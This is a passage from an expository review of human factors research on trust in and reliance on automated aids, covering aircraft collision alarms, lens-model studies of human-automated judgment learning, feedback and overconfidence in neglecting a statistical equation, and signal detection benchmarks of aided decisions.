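Pilots did no better than non-pilots. Pritchett and Hansman take this as a sign that pilots have no training or practice in this kind of detection. But with eight pilots and eleven non-pilots, the experiment could have revealed only a large difference.

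### Showing the alarm's criterion

If pilots reject alarms because they cannot see the reason for them, drawing the alarm's criterion on the traffic display might help. Pritchett and Hansman tested this idea with twelve people, of whom three were flight instructors, six had some private flying experience and three had none. Each completed 36 runs with runways 2,000 feet apart. They compared two alarms:

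- The strip alarm sounded when the other aircraft came within 1,350 feet sideways. The researchers chose this distance to match the average threshold of the people in the earlier experiment, so the alarm followed roughly the rule that people follow unaided.
- The probability alarm came from other researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It used the other aircraft's speed, heading and bank, and sounded when the estimated probability of a collision reached one in a thousand even if the pilot climbed and turned away at once.

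The two alarms differ most in how they respond to closing speed. When an intruder on a collision course approached at 15 degrees, the strip alarm sounded about 22 seconds before the collision. The probability alarm sounded about 17 seconds before, when the intruder was only 960 feet away. At 35 degrees, the probability alarm sounded first, at 1,780 feet and 12 seconds before the collision, compared with 9 seconds for the strip alarm. The strip alarm also sounded for every intruder that was going to miss by a safe distance. The probability alarm sounded for about 46% of such intruders when they were slow and nearly all of them when they were fast.

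The researchers crossed three alarm conditions (none, strip and probability) with three displays (no criterion drawn, the strip, and the boundary of the probability alarm). In some runs the display showed the criterion behind the alarm, and in others it showed one that conflicted with the alarm. Participants could ignore the alarm.

Participants' reactions shifted toward whichever criterion was displayed, but much more for the strip than for the probability boundary. In the slow encounters on a collision course, they reacted at 1,240 feet on average with no criterion drawn, 1,320 feet with the strip and 1,210 feet with the probability boundary. Drawing the strip closed nearly three-quarters of the gap to the strip alarm's threshold of 1,350 feet, while drawing the probability boundary closed only about a tenth of the gap to the probability alarm's threshold of 960 feet. Unlike the fixed strip,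 the probability boundary changed shape every second, and Pritchett and Hansman acknowledge that pilots might find it distracting.

Participants were also wary of the probability alarm. They tended to call it premature more often than the strip alarm and to wait longer before acting on it, although neither difference reached statistical significance. They were reliably less certain of their decisions after it sounded than when they had no alarm. Drawing its boundary on the display seemed to bring their responses closer to it, but the responses varied too much to confirm this. Reactions to the fast intruder were also late less often when the boundary was shown, but many were still too late, and each combination of alarm and display had only twelve runs with that intruder.

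A calibrated operator would have relied more on the probability alarm, which gave more warning of the fast intruder and fewer false alarms about the slow one. These participants instead relied slightly more on the alarm that used the same rule they did. They had little chance to correct this, because the experimenters never told them whether an alarm had been right or what their reaction would have led to.

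Asked how the alarms had affected their decisions, six of the twelve said that an alarm could tip a marginal case. Four said the alarms caught their attention or let them scan the display less often. People who use an alarm in these ways are treating it as one more cue, as in the hybrid lens model, even if its designers intended it as a command.

### Why pilots check the alarm

Pritchett and Hansman conclude from these experiments that pilots assess the danger in parallel with the alarm and then reconcile the two judgments. They identify several reasons for this. Pilots may fear that the system will miss a threat or react too late, may have learned from false alarms to expect another, or may believe that they have information the system lacks. Pilots also weigh their confidence in the alarm against their confidence in their own reasoning, and when the two are about equal, small features of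 the situation may determine which one they follow.

This account fits the pilots' higher compliance with the plainest display, which gave them less reason to trust their own judgment. This is still an inference, because the researchers observed what the pilots flew but did not record their reasoning during each alarm.

Checking a command takes time even when the pilot ends up agreeing with it. TCAS's designers allowed pilots five seconds to react to a command, with no extra time to reassess the traffic. Because some pilots who comply have checked first, the compliance rate understates the effect of doubt.

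Pilots may continue to doubt a good collision alarm even after they have experience with it. Because the alarm is for rare events, they seldom see it succeed, and because it is designed to be cautious, they hear it sound unnecessarily. Pilots who do not understand why a correct alarm sounded early may even remember it as another false alarm.

Pritchett and Hansman consider two remedies. The first is to make the command mandatory and remove any information that might lead pilots to disagree. This should raise compliance, but pilots could no longer catch the system's mistakes. Pritchett and Hansman prefer the second, which is to show pilots how the alarm works, so that they comply when it is right and can still object when they know better. They concede that some alarms may be too complex to explain on a display that pilots have only seconds to read.

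### Comparing people with candidate alarms

The original researchers relied largely on comparisons of averages. Analysis of variance, the standard method for such comparisons, can show that people reacted sooner with one display than with another, but not how each person combined the cues or whether two judges who reacted at the same time on average did so for the same reasons. So Pritchett and Hansman had to infer the distance rule from the finding that distance at the moment of reaction varied less across encounters than time did.

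Bisantz and Pritchett (2003), in *Measuring the fit between human judgments and automated alerting algorithms*, reanalysed an earlier study of aircraft collision detection with the n-system lens model, treating people and a set of candidate alarm algorithms as judges of the same encounters. They found the same main effects as the analysis of variance, but could see more clearly which information people had relied on and how the displays had affected their judgments. They also identified how people's judgments resembled those of the algorithms and how they differed.

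The strip and probability alarms show why a designer needs this detail. Participants in Pritchett and Hansman's detection experiment used much the same cue as the strip alarm, but the distance at which they reacted varied by hundreds of feet. In lens model terms, they would match this alarm fairly well in knowledge and less well in consistency. They differed more fundamentally from the probability alarm, which gives weight to closing speed, a cue they almost ignored. A line on the display would probably bring people closer to the strip alarm, but bringing them closer to the probability alarm would require changing what they look for.

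A close match between an alarm and people's judgments does not show that the alarm is good. A designer who chose the alarm that best matched those judgments would favour something like the strip alarm. Pilots would readily accept it, but, like their own rule, it would warn them too late of a fast intruder. It would still help a pilot who was looking elsewhere, but it could not correct the judgment of one who was watching. The comparison is more useful for finding situations in which a more accurate alarm will surprise its users, so that training and displays can prepare them.

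Researchers can analyze how people work without an alarm to predict where they will disagree with one, but this doesn't show how people will respond to the disagreement when the alarm sounds. To study that, researchers have to record what people think before they see the aid's judgment and what people decide afterwards.

### From two people to a person and a machine

Kenneth Hammond, who brought the lens model into the study of professional judgment, had already developed experiments of this kind for pairs of people. As Dhami and Olsson recount in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm* (2008), Hammond proposed in 1965 that the lens model could explain why two people who want the same outcome and see the same facts can still disagree. He called it cognitive conflict when they disagree because they weigh the cues differently. In 1966 Hammond, Wilkins and Todd extended the approach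 to interpersonal learning, which covers what people learn from and about each other.

In a typical experiment, two people trained separately to rely on different cues. For each new case, they then stated their own judgments before agreeing on a joint one. The experimenter could also ask them to predict each other's judgments, to see what each had learned about the other.

Berndt Brehmer reviewed the early experiments in 1976 and found that people soon gave up the differences between their policies but became less consistent as they did so, and this inconsistency kept them disagreeing about as much as before. The same could happen with an automated aid. A person who is trying to adopt the aid's way of judging may look as far from it as ever because they don't yet apply the new policy consistently.

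Bass and Pritchett (2008), in *Human-Automated Judge Learning*, replaced one of the two people with an automated judge. Their method has three phases. People first learn to make the judgments alone. They then judge more cases, giving their own answer, seeing the automated judge's answer and settling on a final one. In the last phase, they judge cases themselves and try to predict the automated judge's answers.

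| Measure | What the analyst compares |
|---|---|
| Conflict | The person's initial judgments and the automated judge's |
| Compromise | How much closer the final judgments are to the automated judge's than the initial ones were |
| Adaptation | Whether the person's initial judgments move toward the automated judge's over time |
| Predictive accuracy | The person's predictions of the automated judge's outputs and the actual outputs |
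| Actual similarity | The person's own judgments and the automated judge's outputs |
| Assumed similarity | The person's own judgments and the person's predictions of the automated judge's outputs |

The method also measures the achievement of both judges. Because it is built on the lens model, an analyst can examine whether a person's low achievement or high conflict comes from poor knowledge of the cues or from poor cognitive control, also called consistency.

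Compromise and adaptation are easy to confuse. Suppose someone puts the chance of a conflict between two aircraft at 30%, sees that the automated judge puts it at 70%, and settles on 60%. The person has compromised by moving three-quarters of the way to the automated estimate. If the person's estimates for similar cases before seeing the output later rise to 50%, the person has also adapted. If those initial estimates stay at 30%, the person still depends on the output every time and would go back to the old judgment if the aid failed.

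The last phase tests whether people understand the aid separately from whether they agree with it. A person may know exactly how the aid works and deliberately judge differently, like a pilot who knows that the alarm does not take radio calls into account. Another may agree with the aid in most cases but have no idea when it will differ, and so cannot tell which outputs to check.

### The air traffic experiment

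Bass and Pritchett tried the method on a simplified air traffic task in which participants predicted conflicts between aircraft. They divided participants into four groups, depending on whether participants trained with sensor noise, which makes the cues less dependable, and whether they saw information about the automated judge's strategy.

The strategy information changed how much participants conflicted with the automated judge and how far they compromised with it. Participants also learned from the judge over time. An earlier report on the method, *Human-Automated Judgment Learning* (Bass and Pritchett, 2002), likewise found that participants tended to compromise as the experiment went on. The abstracts of the two papers give neither the number of participants nor the size of any effect, so they are better evidence that the measures are useful than of how strongly people respond to such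 an aid.

Men judged more accurately than women before participants saw the automated judge's output, and the output eliminated this difference. People who move toward the same output also move toward each other, whether the output is good or bad, so the result does not prove that the output improved the weaker judges' accuracy. To show that the aid helped, an analyst has to compare final achievement with initial achievement in each group.

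Participants with higher achievement were better at predicting the automated judge. They could have done this without understanding it at all, though skilled judges may well understand an aid better. Suppose the automated judge's outputs correlate 0.9 with the truth and its errors are unrelated to the participants' errors. The judgments of someone with an achievement of 0.8 will then correlate 0.72 with its outputs, and those of someone with an achievement of 0.5 will correlate 0.45. If both gave their own answers as predictions, the more skilled person would predict much better. Predictions that matched the aid's outputs more closely than the person's own judgments did would be evidence of understanding.

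The 2002 paper also reports a trend for participants to think their judgments were closer to the automated judge's than they were (assumed similarity exceeded actual similarity). This would happen if people assumed the aid judged as they did wherever they didn't know how it judged.

On a flight deck, that assumption could lead a pilot to distrust a good alarm because of its correct outputs. A pilot who thinks the probability alarm uses a distance rule will expect it to sound when the other aircraft comes within about 1,350 feet. If it sounds at 1,780 feet because the aircraft is closing fast, the pilot will probably take it for a false alarm. If it stays silent at 1,200 feet because the aircraft is closing slowly, the pilot may think it has failed.

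### Compromise and calibrated reliance

The finding that people compromise with an automated judge over time shows that the aid influences them, but whether that influence is good depends on how accurate each judge is. Adopting the aid's answer outright improves accuracy only if the aid is the better judge. Moving part of the way toward its answer can help even if the aid is worse, as long as the two make different errors and the person doesn't move too far.

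Suppose a controller estimates how far apart two aircraft will pass. The controller's typical error (the root of the mean squared error) is p, the aid's is a, and the two sets of errors are unrelated and average zero. If the controller moves a fraction w of the way from the initial estimate to the aid's, the typical error of the final estimate is

√((1 − w)²p² + w²a²),

which is smaller than p only when w is less than 2p²/(p² + a²). The table shows the results for a controller whose own typical error is one mile.

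| How far the controller moves toward the aid | Final error if the aid's error is 0.5 miles | Final error if the aid's error is 2 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% of the way | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 50% of the way | 0.56 | 1.12 |
| 80% of the way | 0.45 | 1.61 |
| All the way | 0.50 | 2.00 |

A controller who always moves halfway toward the aid's judgment cuts the typical error almost by half with the accurate aid, but does worse with the poor aid than with no aid. A calibrated controller would move 80% of the way toward the accurate aid's judgment and 20% of the way toward the poor one's.

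Someone who learns from an accurate aid will judge better alone, which helps if the aid fails. But the person and the aid may also begin to make the same mistakes, so combining their judgments helps less. A person who has fully adopted the aid's policy can no longer check it independently. Hammond's measures count convergence as a success because they were developed from the study of disputes, where agreement is often the goal, but some disagreement between an operator and a decision aid is worth keeping.

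Bass and Pritchett varied the person's training and the display but not the accuracy of the automated judge, so their experiment can show that people came to rely on it more, but not that they would have relied less on a worse one. An experimenter could test this with the same three phases by making the automated judge less accurate partway through and measuring whether compromise fell. Participants would first have to notice the change, and how easily they did so would depend on what the experimenter told them about the automated judge's performance.

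## What feedback about the aid does to trust and accuracy

Suppose an operator has just classified an approaching aircraft as friendly, against the advice of an aid. With outcome feedback, the operator learns the right answer, which is that the aircraft was hostile. Cognitive feedback describes how the cues, the judgments and the truth are related over many cases. The operator might learn that speed predicts hostility better than altitude does, or that the aid ignores altitude. Calibration feedback compares confidence with accuracy. An operator whose confidence averaged 80% might learn that only 65% of their judgments were right.

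Outcome feedback is the easiest of these to give, and operators sometimes get it from their everyday work. But people learn little from it when the cues are uncertain.

### Why the right answer teaches slowly

People can learn little about a rule from one outcome, because with imperfect cues a good rule regularly gives wrong answers and a bad rule often gives right ones. In *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, Sieck and Arkes (2005) review several accounts of what goes wrong, including one in which people change their rule after an error even when it was the best available.

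Suppose a person has two rules, one right 74% of the time and the other 62%, and switches rules after every error. They will abandon the better rule after 26% of the cases in which they use it, and the worse rule after 38%. In the long run they will use the better rule in only 59% of cases and be right 69% of the time, however often they are shown the right answer.

Another explanation may be that people judge a new case by recalling the first few similar ones that come to mind. They would then be relying on a tiny sample even after seeing hundreds of cases. Their confidence may keep growing anyway, because successes raise it more than failures lower it.

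Dhami and Mumpower (2018) recount in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* that Hammond used the lens model equation to compare forms of feedback. In a 1973 experiment, he and two colleagues found that people who received the right answer after each case (outcome feedback) did worse than people who received no feedback. Callahan (1990) expected that providing a forecast and its standard error together would overcome the harm done by outcome feedback, but it did not.

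People can learn from outcomes under better conditions. Sieck and Arkes cite a study in which expert bridge players, who learn the result of every hand, were very accurate in judging their chances of making a contract, while less experienced players were overconfident. In another study, people who had studied 240 fictitious patients made more correct diagnoses than people who had studied 80, but were no more confident.

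Learning about an aid from outcomes is harder than learning a task from them, because the operator must also have looked at the aid's output. Even then, the outcome shows whether the operator or the aid is the better judge only when they disagreed.

### Information about the task and about the judge

Cognitive feedback includes task information, which describes how the cues relate to the truth, and cognitive information, which describes how the person has been using the cues and how consistently.

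Youmans and Stone (2005), in *To thy own self be true*, tested task information and cognitive information separately and together. Participants judged the incomes of people who had answered the General Social Survey, a large American opinion survey, then received feedback and judged the same incomes again. Task information made them more accurate. Cognitive information had little effect alone, but participants who received both kinds improved most. This makes sense because people who learn only that they have been giving education twice the weight of age cannot tell which weights to change, if any, until they also know the correct ones.

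Task information worked mainly by making participants more consistent and narrowing the spread of their judgments. A narrower spread helps because people with weak cues tend to make judgments that are too extreme. Suppose incomes have a standard deviation of $20,000, and a person's judgments are right on average and correlate 0.5 with the true incomes. If the judgments vary as widely as the incomes do, the typical error is $20,000, no better than guessing the average for everyone. Halving the spread cuts the typical error to about $17,300. Achievement, the correlation between judgments and true incomes, stays at 0.5, so the lens model equation would not show this improvement.

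*Effects of cognitive feedback components* (1994) repeated the task and procedures of a 1992 experiment by Balzer and colleagues and again found that people improved only if they received task information. These results agree with Karelaia and Hogarth's finding that people learned faster when they knew how the cues related to the criterion.

Experts may gain less from feedback. In *On the effectiveness of cognitive feedback from an interface agent*, ten specialists diagnosed problems in complex industrial machinery with a system that retrieved similar past cases. Task information from the system changed neither their performance nor their mental effort. With ten people, the experiment could have detected only a large effect, but the specialists probably also knew much of the information already.

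### Telling people how the aid judges

Designers can describe an aid's judgments to its user just as they can describe a person's. Younho Seong and Ann Bisantz tested this in *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust* (2008). They worried that people who lose trust in a malfunctioning aid may ignore it altogether. Their participants identified aircraft using aids of varying quality, and some also received lens-model information about the aid.

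Better aids led to better performance and higher trust. Participants with the lens-model information performed significantly better than those without it, and could compensate for a poor aid. Their trust also matched the aid's quality more closely. The study's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it supports the method but doesn't show how much a designer could gain from it.

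An operator can compensate for a poor aid in two ways. The simpler is to give it less weight, which requires knowing only how accurate it is. The operator can also correct particular mistakes if they know the aid's policy.

Suppose an aircraft's speed and altitude each correlate 0.6 with how hostile it is, but not with each other. One aid uses only speed and is perfectly consistent. Another weighs both cues correctly but adds enough random error that its outputs also correlate 0.6 with hostility. The aids are equally accurate, so an operator who learned only their accuracy would treat them alike.

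If the operator has time to check one cue, combining altitude with the speed-only aid in the best way raises the correlation with the truth to 0.85, while checking speed again adds nothing. With the erratic aid, checking either cue raises the correlation to only 0.69. An operator who knows that the speed-only aid ignores altitude knows to check it, but similar knowledge can't correct the erratic aid's errors because they follow no pattern.

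Seong and Bisantz's results don't show which of these things participants did. Participants may also have learned about the task from the description of the aid. If people learn that an accurate aid relies heavily on speed, they can infer that speed is a good cue and judge better even when they disregard the aid. An experimenter could check for this by removing the aid and measuring how well participants judge alone.

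The trust result needs similarly careful interpretation, because Patton and Wickens found that an aid's reliability affects trust ratings more than behaviour. In this experiment, though, performance also improved, which suggests that the information changed what participants did as well as how they rated the aid.

*Trust, Automation, and Feedback* proposes giving operators the lens-model information in advance, which it calls feedforward. Operators would then not have to judge an aid from a handful of cases. But figures from past cases become misleading if a sensor drifts, so operators would still need current evidence about the aid's accuracy.

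### Overconfidence and the unopened equation

Even excellent information about an aid does not help people who never consult the aid. Sieck and Arkes describe a statistical formula that accurately distinguished emergency patients with acute heart disease from those without. Doctors had to use the formula during a trial period. When the researchers later left it available in the same emergency room, doctors used it for 2.8% of patients.

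Overconfidence could explain such neglect. People who overrate their judgment will see little reason to consult an aid, even if they know exactly how accurate it is. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, people picked which of three baseball players had won an annual award. The researchers gave them a simple rule and told them it would be right about 75% of the time. People who knew more about baseball were more confident, used the rule less and picked fewer winners. But this is only a correlation, and knowledgeable people may neglect a rule for other reasons, such as pride.

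Sieck and Arkes tried to reduce overconfidence to test whether it causes the neglect. They asked participants to imagine being new attorneys at a law firm. For each prospective juror, participants predicted whether the juror thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end his or her own life, and gave a probability from 50% to 100% that their prediction was right. They had five cues about each juror: age, party affiliation, alcohol use, attendance at religious services and attitude to premarital sex. The jurors were real people who had answered the General Social Survey in 1993.

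Participants could click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction and its estimated probability of being right. The researchers told them that the equation had been right for 77% of the people used to build it and might do slightly worse with new people. It was right for 74% of the new cases. Predictions based only on the best single cue, attitude to premarital sex, would have been right for 70%.

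In the first experiment, 114 students judged 120 jurors and then another 60 as a test. Students without the equation were right about 62% of the time, and those with it 65%. Both groups were about 76% confident. Opening the equation took only a click, but students opened it for fewer than half of the jurors in the test. Receiving the right answers during the first 120 cases did not improve their accuracy or calibration in the test.

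After the test, students overestimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. Those who had not received the right answers estimated 61%, but the true figure was about 24%. Those who had received them estimated 49%, but the true figure was about 25%. The equation was right in about three-quarters of these disagreements, so the students would have done better to accept its answer.

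Students may have learned little about the equation from the right answers because they opened it so rarely. Students working without the equation disagreed with it on a quarter of jurors. A student who opened it for a random 30% of the 120 training cases would therefore see about nine disagreements. The equation would typically be right in seven of them, and coin flips would do at least that well about one time in eleven. A student who opened it every time would see about 30 disagreements, with the equation right in 22 or 23, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

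Some students used the equation mainly for reassurance. One opened it to check an intuition but wrote, "If they did differ, however, I still went with my gut feeling." *The Confidence Equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, describes a similar pattern among people making predictions with AI advice. They followed the AI more readily when its recommendation was close to a figure from the previous year, and fell back on intuition when the two conflicted. Those who moved their predictions further toward the AI's recommendation made smaller errors, so many participants had probably relied on it too little.

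### Ordinary and enhanced calibration feedback

Sieck and Arkes thought the students might have lacked motivation, so they paid the 148 participants in their second experiment. All of them could open the equation and received the right answers during training. Before the test, some also saw bar graphs showing their average confidence beside their percentage correct. One graph covered all the training cases, one the cases in which they had agreed with the equation, and one the cases in which they had disagreed. While each graph was on the screen, they answered one question about whether they had been overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated.

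The researchers separately varied what they called performance monitoring. Every 40 cases, they asked some participants whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation.

In the third experiment, 75 students made 60 training judgments without being shown the right answers. Half then received an enhanced form of calibration feedback. They saw a graph of their confidence and accuracy, then had to enter both figures from memory, state whether they had been overconfident, and say how much to adjust and in which direction. They could look at the graph again, but could not continue until every entry was correct. The equation was available only in the test.

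| Feedback before the test | Cases in which participants opened the equation | Correct | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: none | 43% | 65% | 12 |
| Experiment 1: right answers | 30% | 65% | 11 |
| Experiment 2: right answers | 29% | 67% | 7 |
| Experiment 2: right answers and graphs | 26% | 67% | 6 |
| Experiment 2: right answers and monitoring | 39% | 67% | 8 |
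| Experiment 2: right answers, graphs and monitoring | 48% | 68% | 6 |
| Experiment 3: none | 48% | 64% | 10 |
| Experiment 3: enhanced calibration feedback | 68% | 68% | 6 |

All figures come from the test. The table omits the students in the first experiment who had no equation. The experiments differed in procedure, so comparisons are safest within each one.

The ordinary graphs had no detectable effect. Sieck and Arkes suggest that some participants may have dismissed the training cases as unusually hard, while others refused to believe that they judged so badly. Students who received the enhanced feedback opened the equation more often, and their answers matched it for 87% of jurors, compared with 78% in the control group.

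Most of those matches would have happened anyway. In the first experiment, students working alone matched the equation for 75% of jurors. If the same baseline applies here, the control group adopted the equation's answer in only about 12% of the cases in which they would otherwise have disagreed with it, compared with about 48% for the group with enhanced feedback. This estimate is rough because the baseline comes from different students, but it shows a much larger change in reliance than the matching rates do.

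The evidence that lower confidence caused this change is less direct. Average confidence in the test was 74% in both groups, so overconfidence fell because the informed students were right more often. Sieck and Arkes expected this because students who opened the equation saw its probabilities, which averaged about 75% and could have raised their confidence again. In a separate check without the equation, the enhanced feedback lowered average confidence from 74.6% to 71.1% and left accuracy about the same.

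A simpler explanation may be that the students compared two numbers. Some had just typed in their own percentage correct from memory when they learned that an equation had been right 77% of the time. The control group had received no feedback and could only guess at their own accuracy.

Sieck and Arkes never compared the ordinary and enhanced forms directly. The enhanced form required more effort, and students also received it before they had formed the habit of leaving the equation unopened. Either difference could explain why it worked. An earlier study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggests that effort matters, because people's calibration improved after a single session of 200 judgments followed by intensive feedback.

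Even students who had received the enhanced feedback still overestimated their own accuracy when they differed from the equation. They estimated that they were right in 54% of these cases, but they were right in only about 20%.

Performance monitoring raised the use of the equation without reducing overconfidence. The question strongly encouraged participants to open the equation during training but did not require it, and Sieck and Arkes suggest that familiarity made the equation more acceptable. Participants may also have learned how good it was. Their proportion of correct answers hardly changed, although their probability judgments became somewhat more accurate.

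### Summaries in general terms or in detail

The format of feedback does not always matter. In *Effects of cognitive feedback components*, neither the display format nor the amount of elaboration made much difference. People may have been willing to use information about the task in any form, whereas Sieck and Arkes's participants had to accept unwelcome news about themselves.

Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, compared two summary formats using a chatbot built on a large language model. Participants chose between two options by uncovering facts about them one at a time, and could take notes. In one condition, the chatbot summarized the gist of the notes. In another, it gave a verbatim summary that kept the specific details. A control group had no chatbot. Each of the two experiments had 54 participants. In the second, participants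 lost three points for every fact they uncovered and gained 50 for choosing the better option.

In the second experiment, participants with summaries chose the better option more often than the control group, especially when important and unimportant facts came in random order. With random order, gist summaries helped more than verbatim ones. Participants with gist summaries felt more confident about the information. But the type of summary had no reliable effect on whether participants stopped searching at the right time. About 44% of participants with gist summaries and 42% with verbatim ones stopped within the best range.

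Participants who rated themselves more confident earned fewer points, with a correlation of −0.42. Quan and Chin suggest this was because confident people relied less on the chatbot, which would fit Sieck and Arkes's account. But points measure success at the task, not reliance on the chatbot, and this was one of many correlations they examined.

The chatbot only reorganised what participants had already written, so they learned nothing from it about their own accuracy or the chatbot's. The experiment shows that a good summary can help people choose, but it cannot show whether gist or verbatim feedback would help them rely on an accurate aid more than on a poor one.

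### Knowing the aid and knowing oneself

Seong and Bisantz's participants seem to have responded well to information about the aid, while Sieck and Arkes's participants knew the equation's accuracy from the start and still neglected it. The results are compatible if the two groups lacked different knowledge. When aids vary in quality, people need to learn how good the one they are using is, whereas Sieck and Arkes's participants mostly needed to learn how poor their own judgment was.

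The right amount of reliance depends on the aid's accuracy relative to the operator's, so operators need to know both to calibrate their reliance. The controller in the earlier example has a typical error of one mile when estimating how far apart two aircraft will pass. If the controller's typical error is p, the aid's is a, and the two errors are unrelated, the controller should move p²/(p² + a²) of the way toward the aid's estimate. A controller who wrongly believes that their own typical error is half a mile, and assumes that the aid's is the same, will move halfway.

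| What the controller knows | Final error in miles if the aid's error is 0.5 | Final error in miles if the aid's error is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither error | 0.56 | 1.12 |
| Only their own error | 0.45 | 1.61 |
| Only the aid's error | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Both errors | 0.45 | 0.89 |

Learning about their own error helps the controller with the good aid, as it helped Sieck and Arkes's students, but does harm with the poor one. Overconfidence had limited the controller's reliance on the poor aid. Now less confident but still mistaken about the aid, the controller moves 80% of the way toward its estimates, and the final error rises from 1.12 miles to 1.61.

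Sieck and Arkes tested only one equation, and it was better than the participants. Their enhanced feedback corrected under-reliance, but the experiment doesn't show whether people would have relied less on a worse equation. They also suggest that it may be more practical to raise people's confidence in an equation, for example by having them write about why it is useful, but people could write equally persuasive essays about a bad equation. Seong and Bisantz varied the aid's quality, so their experiment tests calibration better, though it doesn't show whether their participants also misjudged themselves.

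Task information instead improves operators' own judgment, which reduces how much they should rely on the aid. If the controller's own error fell from 1 mile to 0.7, the best adjustment would be 66% of the way toward the good aid's estimate, down from 80%. Operators whose judgment improved through training could therefore rely on the aid too much if they weren't told they had improved.

An experiment on feedback about the aid would need to measure people's trust in the aid, their confidence in themselves and their behaviour as the aid's reliability changed. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) examines performance feedback under changing reliability.

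An operator who knew both averages would still not know which outputs to reject. In Sieck and Arkes's tests, participants' average confidence was only 3 to 7 percentage points higher when they were right than when they were wrong, and enhanced feedback left the gap at 5 points. People who can barely tell their good judgments from their bad ones have little basis for deciding when to overrule an equation that is usually right. These participants would have done best by opening the equation for every juror and copying its answer.

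## Alarms and detection tasks: how far people fall short of the best use of an aid

An operator who has evidence the aid lacks should be able to outperform even a good aid by combining that evidence with the aid's output. Researchers can use signal detection theory to calculate the best performance this combination allows, and then measure how far people fall short of it.

### Sensitivity and threshold

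The theory applies to tasks with two possible states of the world, such as deciding whether a bag contains a knife. Each X-ray image gives a baggage screener some amount of evidence for a knife. Bags with knives give more evidence on average, but some harmless bags look suspicious and some knives are hard to see. The screener says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. With a lower threshold, the screener finds more knives (hits) but also stops more harmless bags (false alarms).

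Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average evidence from targets and from non-targets, in standard deviations. Researchers calculate it from behaviour:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. A screener who finds 84% of the knives and stops 16% of the harmless bags has a d′ of 2. Another who finds 50% of the knives and stops 2% of the harmless bags also has a d′ of about 2. The two are equally good at telling knives from other objects, but the second demands more evidence before saying yes. If half the bags contain knives and the threshold is midway between the two averages, a d′ of 1 gives 69% correct answers, a d′ of 2 gives 84% and a d′ of 3 gives 93%.

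### The best possible combination

Suppose an operator and an aid each have evidence about the same case, and their errors are unrelated. The best combination weights each source's evidence by its d′. The combined evidence from targets then exceeds that from non-targets by d′_human² + d′_aid² on average, and its standard deviation is the square root of that sum. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives the ideal joint sensitivity:

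√(d′_human² + d′_aid²).

Sensitivities of 1 and 2 therefore combine to 2.24. An operator can reach this level only if the aid shows how strong its evidence is. Most alarms give only a yes or no, which discards information. Meyer and Kuchar (2020) calculated the lower maximum that operators can reach with these aids in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*.

| Operator's d′ | Aid's d′ | Ceiling if the aid shares its evidence | Ceiling if the aid says only yes or no |
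|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.24 | 2.06 |

In the bottom row, an operator who uses the yes-or-no aid perfectly raises accuracy from the aid's 84% to only about 85%. Operators gain most when the aid is about as good as they are. When one is much better than the other, the possible gain is so small that modest errors in weighting the aid can make the pair less accurate than the better of the two alone.

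### How far an alarm should move the threshold

An operator makes the best use of a yes-or-no aid by demanding less evidence of a target after an alarm and more after silence. The size of each adjustment depends on the aid's error rates. Suppose an aid catches 90% of targets and raises false alarms on 10% of non-targets. An alarm is nine times as likely when there is a target as when there is not, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a target by nine, and silence divides them by nine.

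If only 5% of 1,000 cases are targets, the aid sounds for 45 of the 50 targets and 95 of the 950 non-targets. Of its 140 alarms, 45 (32%) are right. An operator who has no other evidence, and for whom a miss is no worse than a false alarm, should ignore them all.

An operator who has their own evidence should respond to some alarms but not all. Before the aid gives its output, the odds are 19 to 1 against a target, so the operator should say yes only if their own evidence favours a target by more than 19 to 1. That threshold falls to just over 2 to 1 after an alarm and rises to 171 to 1 if the aid stays silent. The table shows the results for an operator with a d′ of 2.

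| What the operator does in 1,000 cases | Misses | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says no | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Copies the aid | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Uses only their own evidence, as well as possible | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Combines both as well as possible | 17 | 8 | 25 |

The operator in the bottom row says yes after only about 41 of the 140 alarms. No other policy based on the same evidence would produce fewer errors, although a supervisor might suspect this operator of neglecting the aid.

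If a miss were 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should instead act on an alarm unless their own evidence was more than 9 to 1 against it.

In both cases, the operator should demand 81 times as much evidence after silence as after an alarm. Meyer and Kuchar explain that this ratio depends only on the aid's error rates, not on how often targets occur, how serious each kind of error is, or how sensitive the operator is. Researchers can therefore check whether someone gives an aid the right weight by comparing their two thresholds with the ideal ones.

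In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people usually moved their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough. People also adjust too little without an aid, when targets become more common or the payoffs change. Researchers call this "sluggish beta", after the symbol for the threshold. Yet people also responded to warnings that had no connection with the true state of the system, so they relied too little on good aids and too much on useless ones.

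### Benchmarking people against seven strategies

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how far people fall short of the best use of an aid. Participants imagined that they were geologists sorting a fictional mineral into blue and orange strains. Each sample was an image of random dots, each with a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. The researchers told participants that the aid tested each sample's chemistry and was right 93% of the time (a d′ of 3). The aid gave its answer before the image appeared, and participants could disagree with it.

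After practice, each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid, and learned after each one whether they were right. In the first experiment (40 people), the aid named the colour and gave a number for the strength of its evidence. In the second (37 people), it named only the colour. The third (36 people) repeated the first with points for correct answers. The researchers excluded five people who could barely do the task alone.

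The aid improved participants' accuracy, from about 84% to 90% in the first experiment. But they could have scored 93% by copying the aid's answers without looking at the images, and more by combining those answers well with their own.

Bartlett and McCarley used each person's unaided sensitivity to predict how well that person would do under each of seven strategies. The table compares these predictions with the d′ participants achieved with the aid, averaged over the three experiments.

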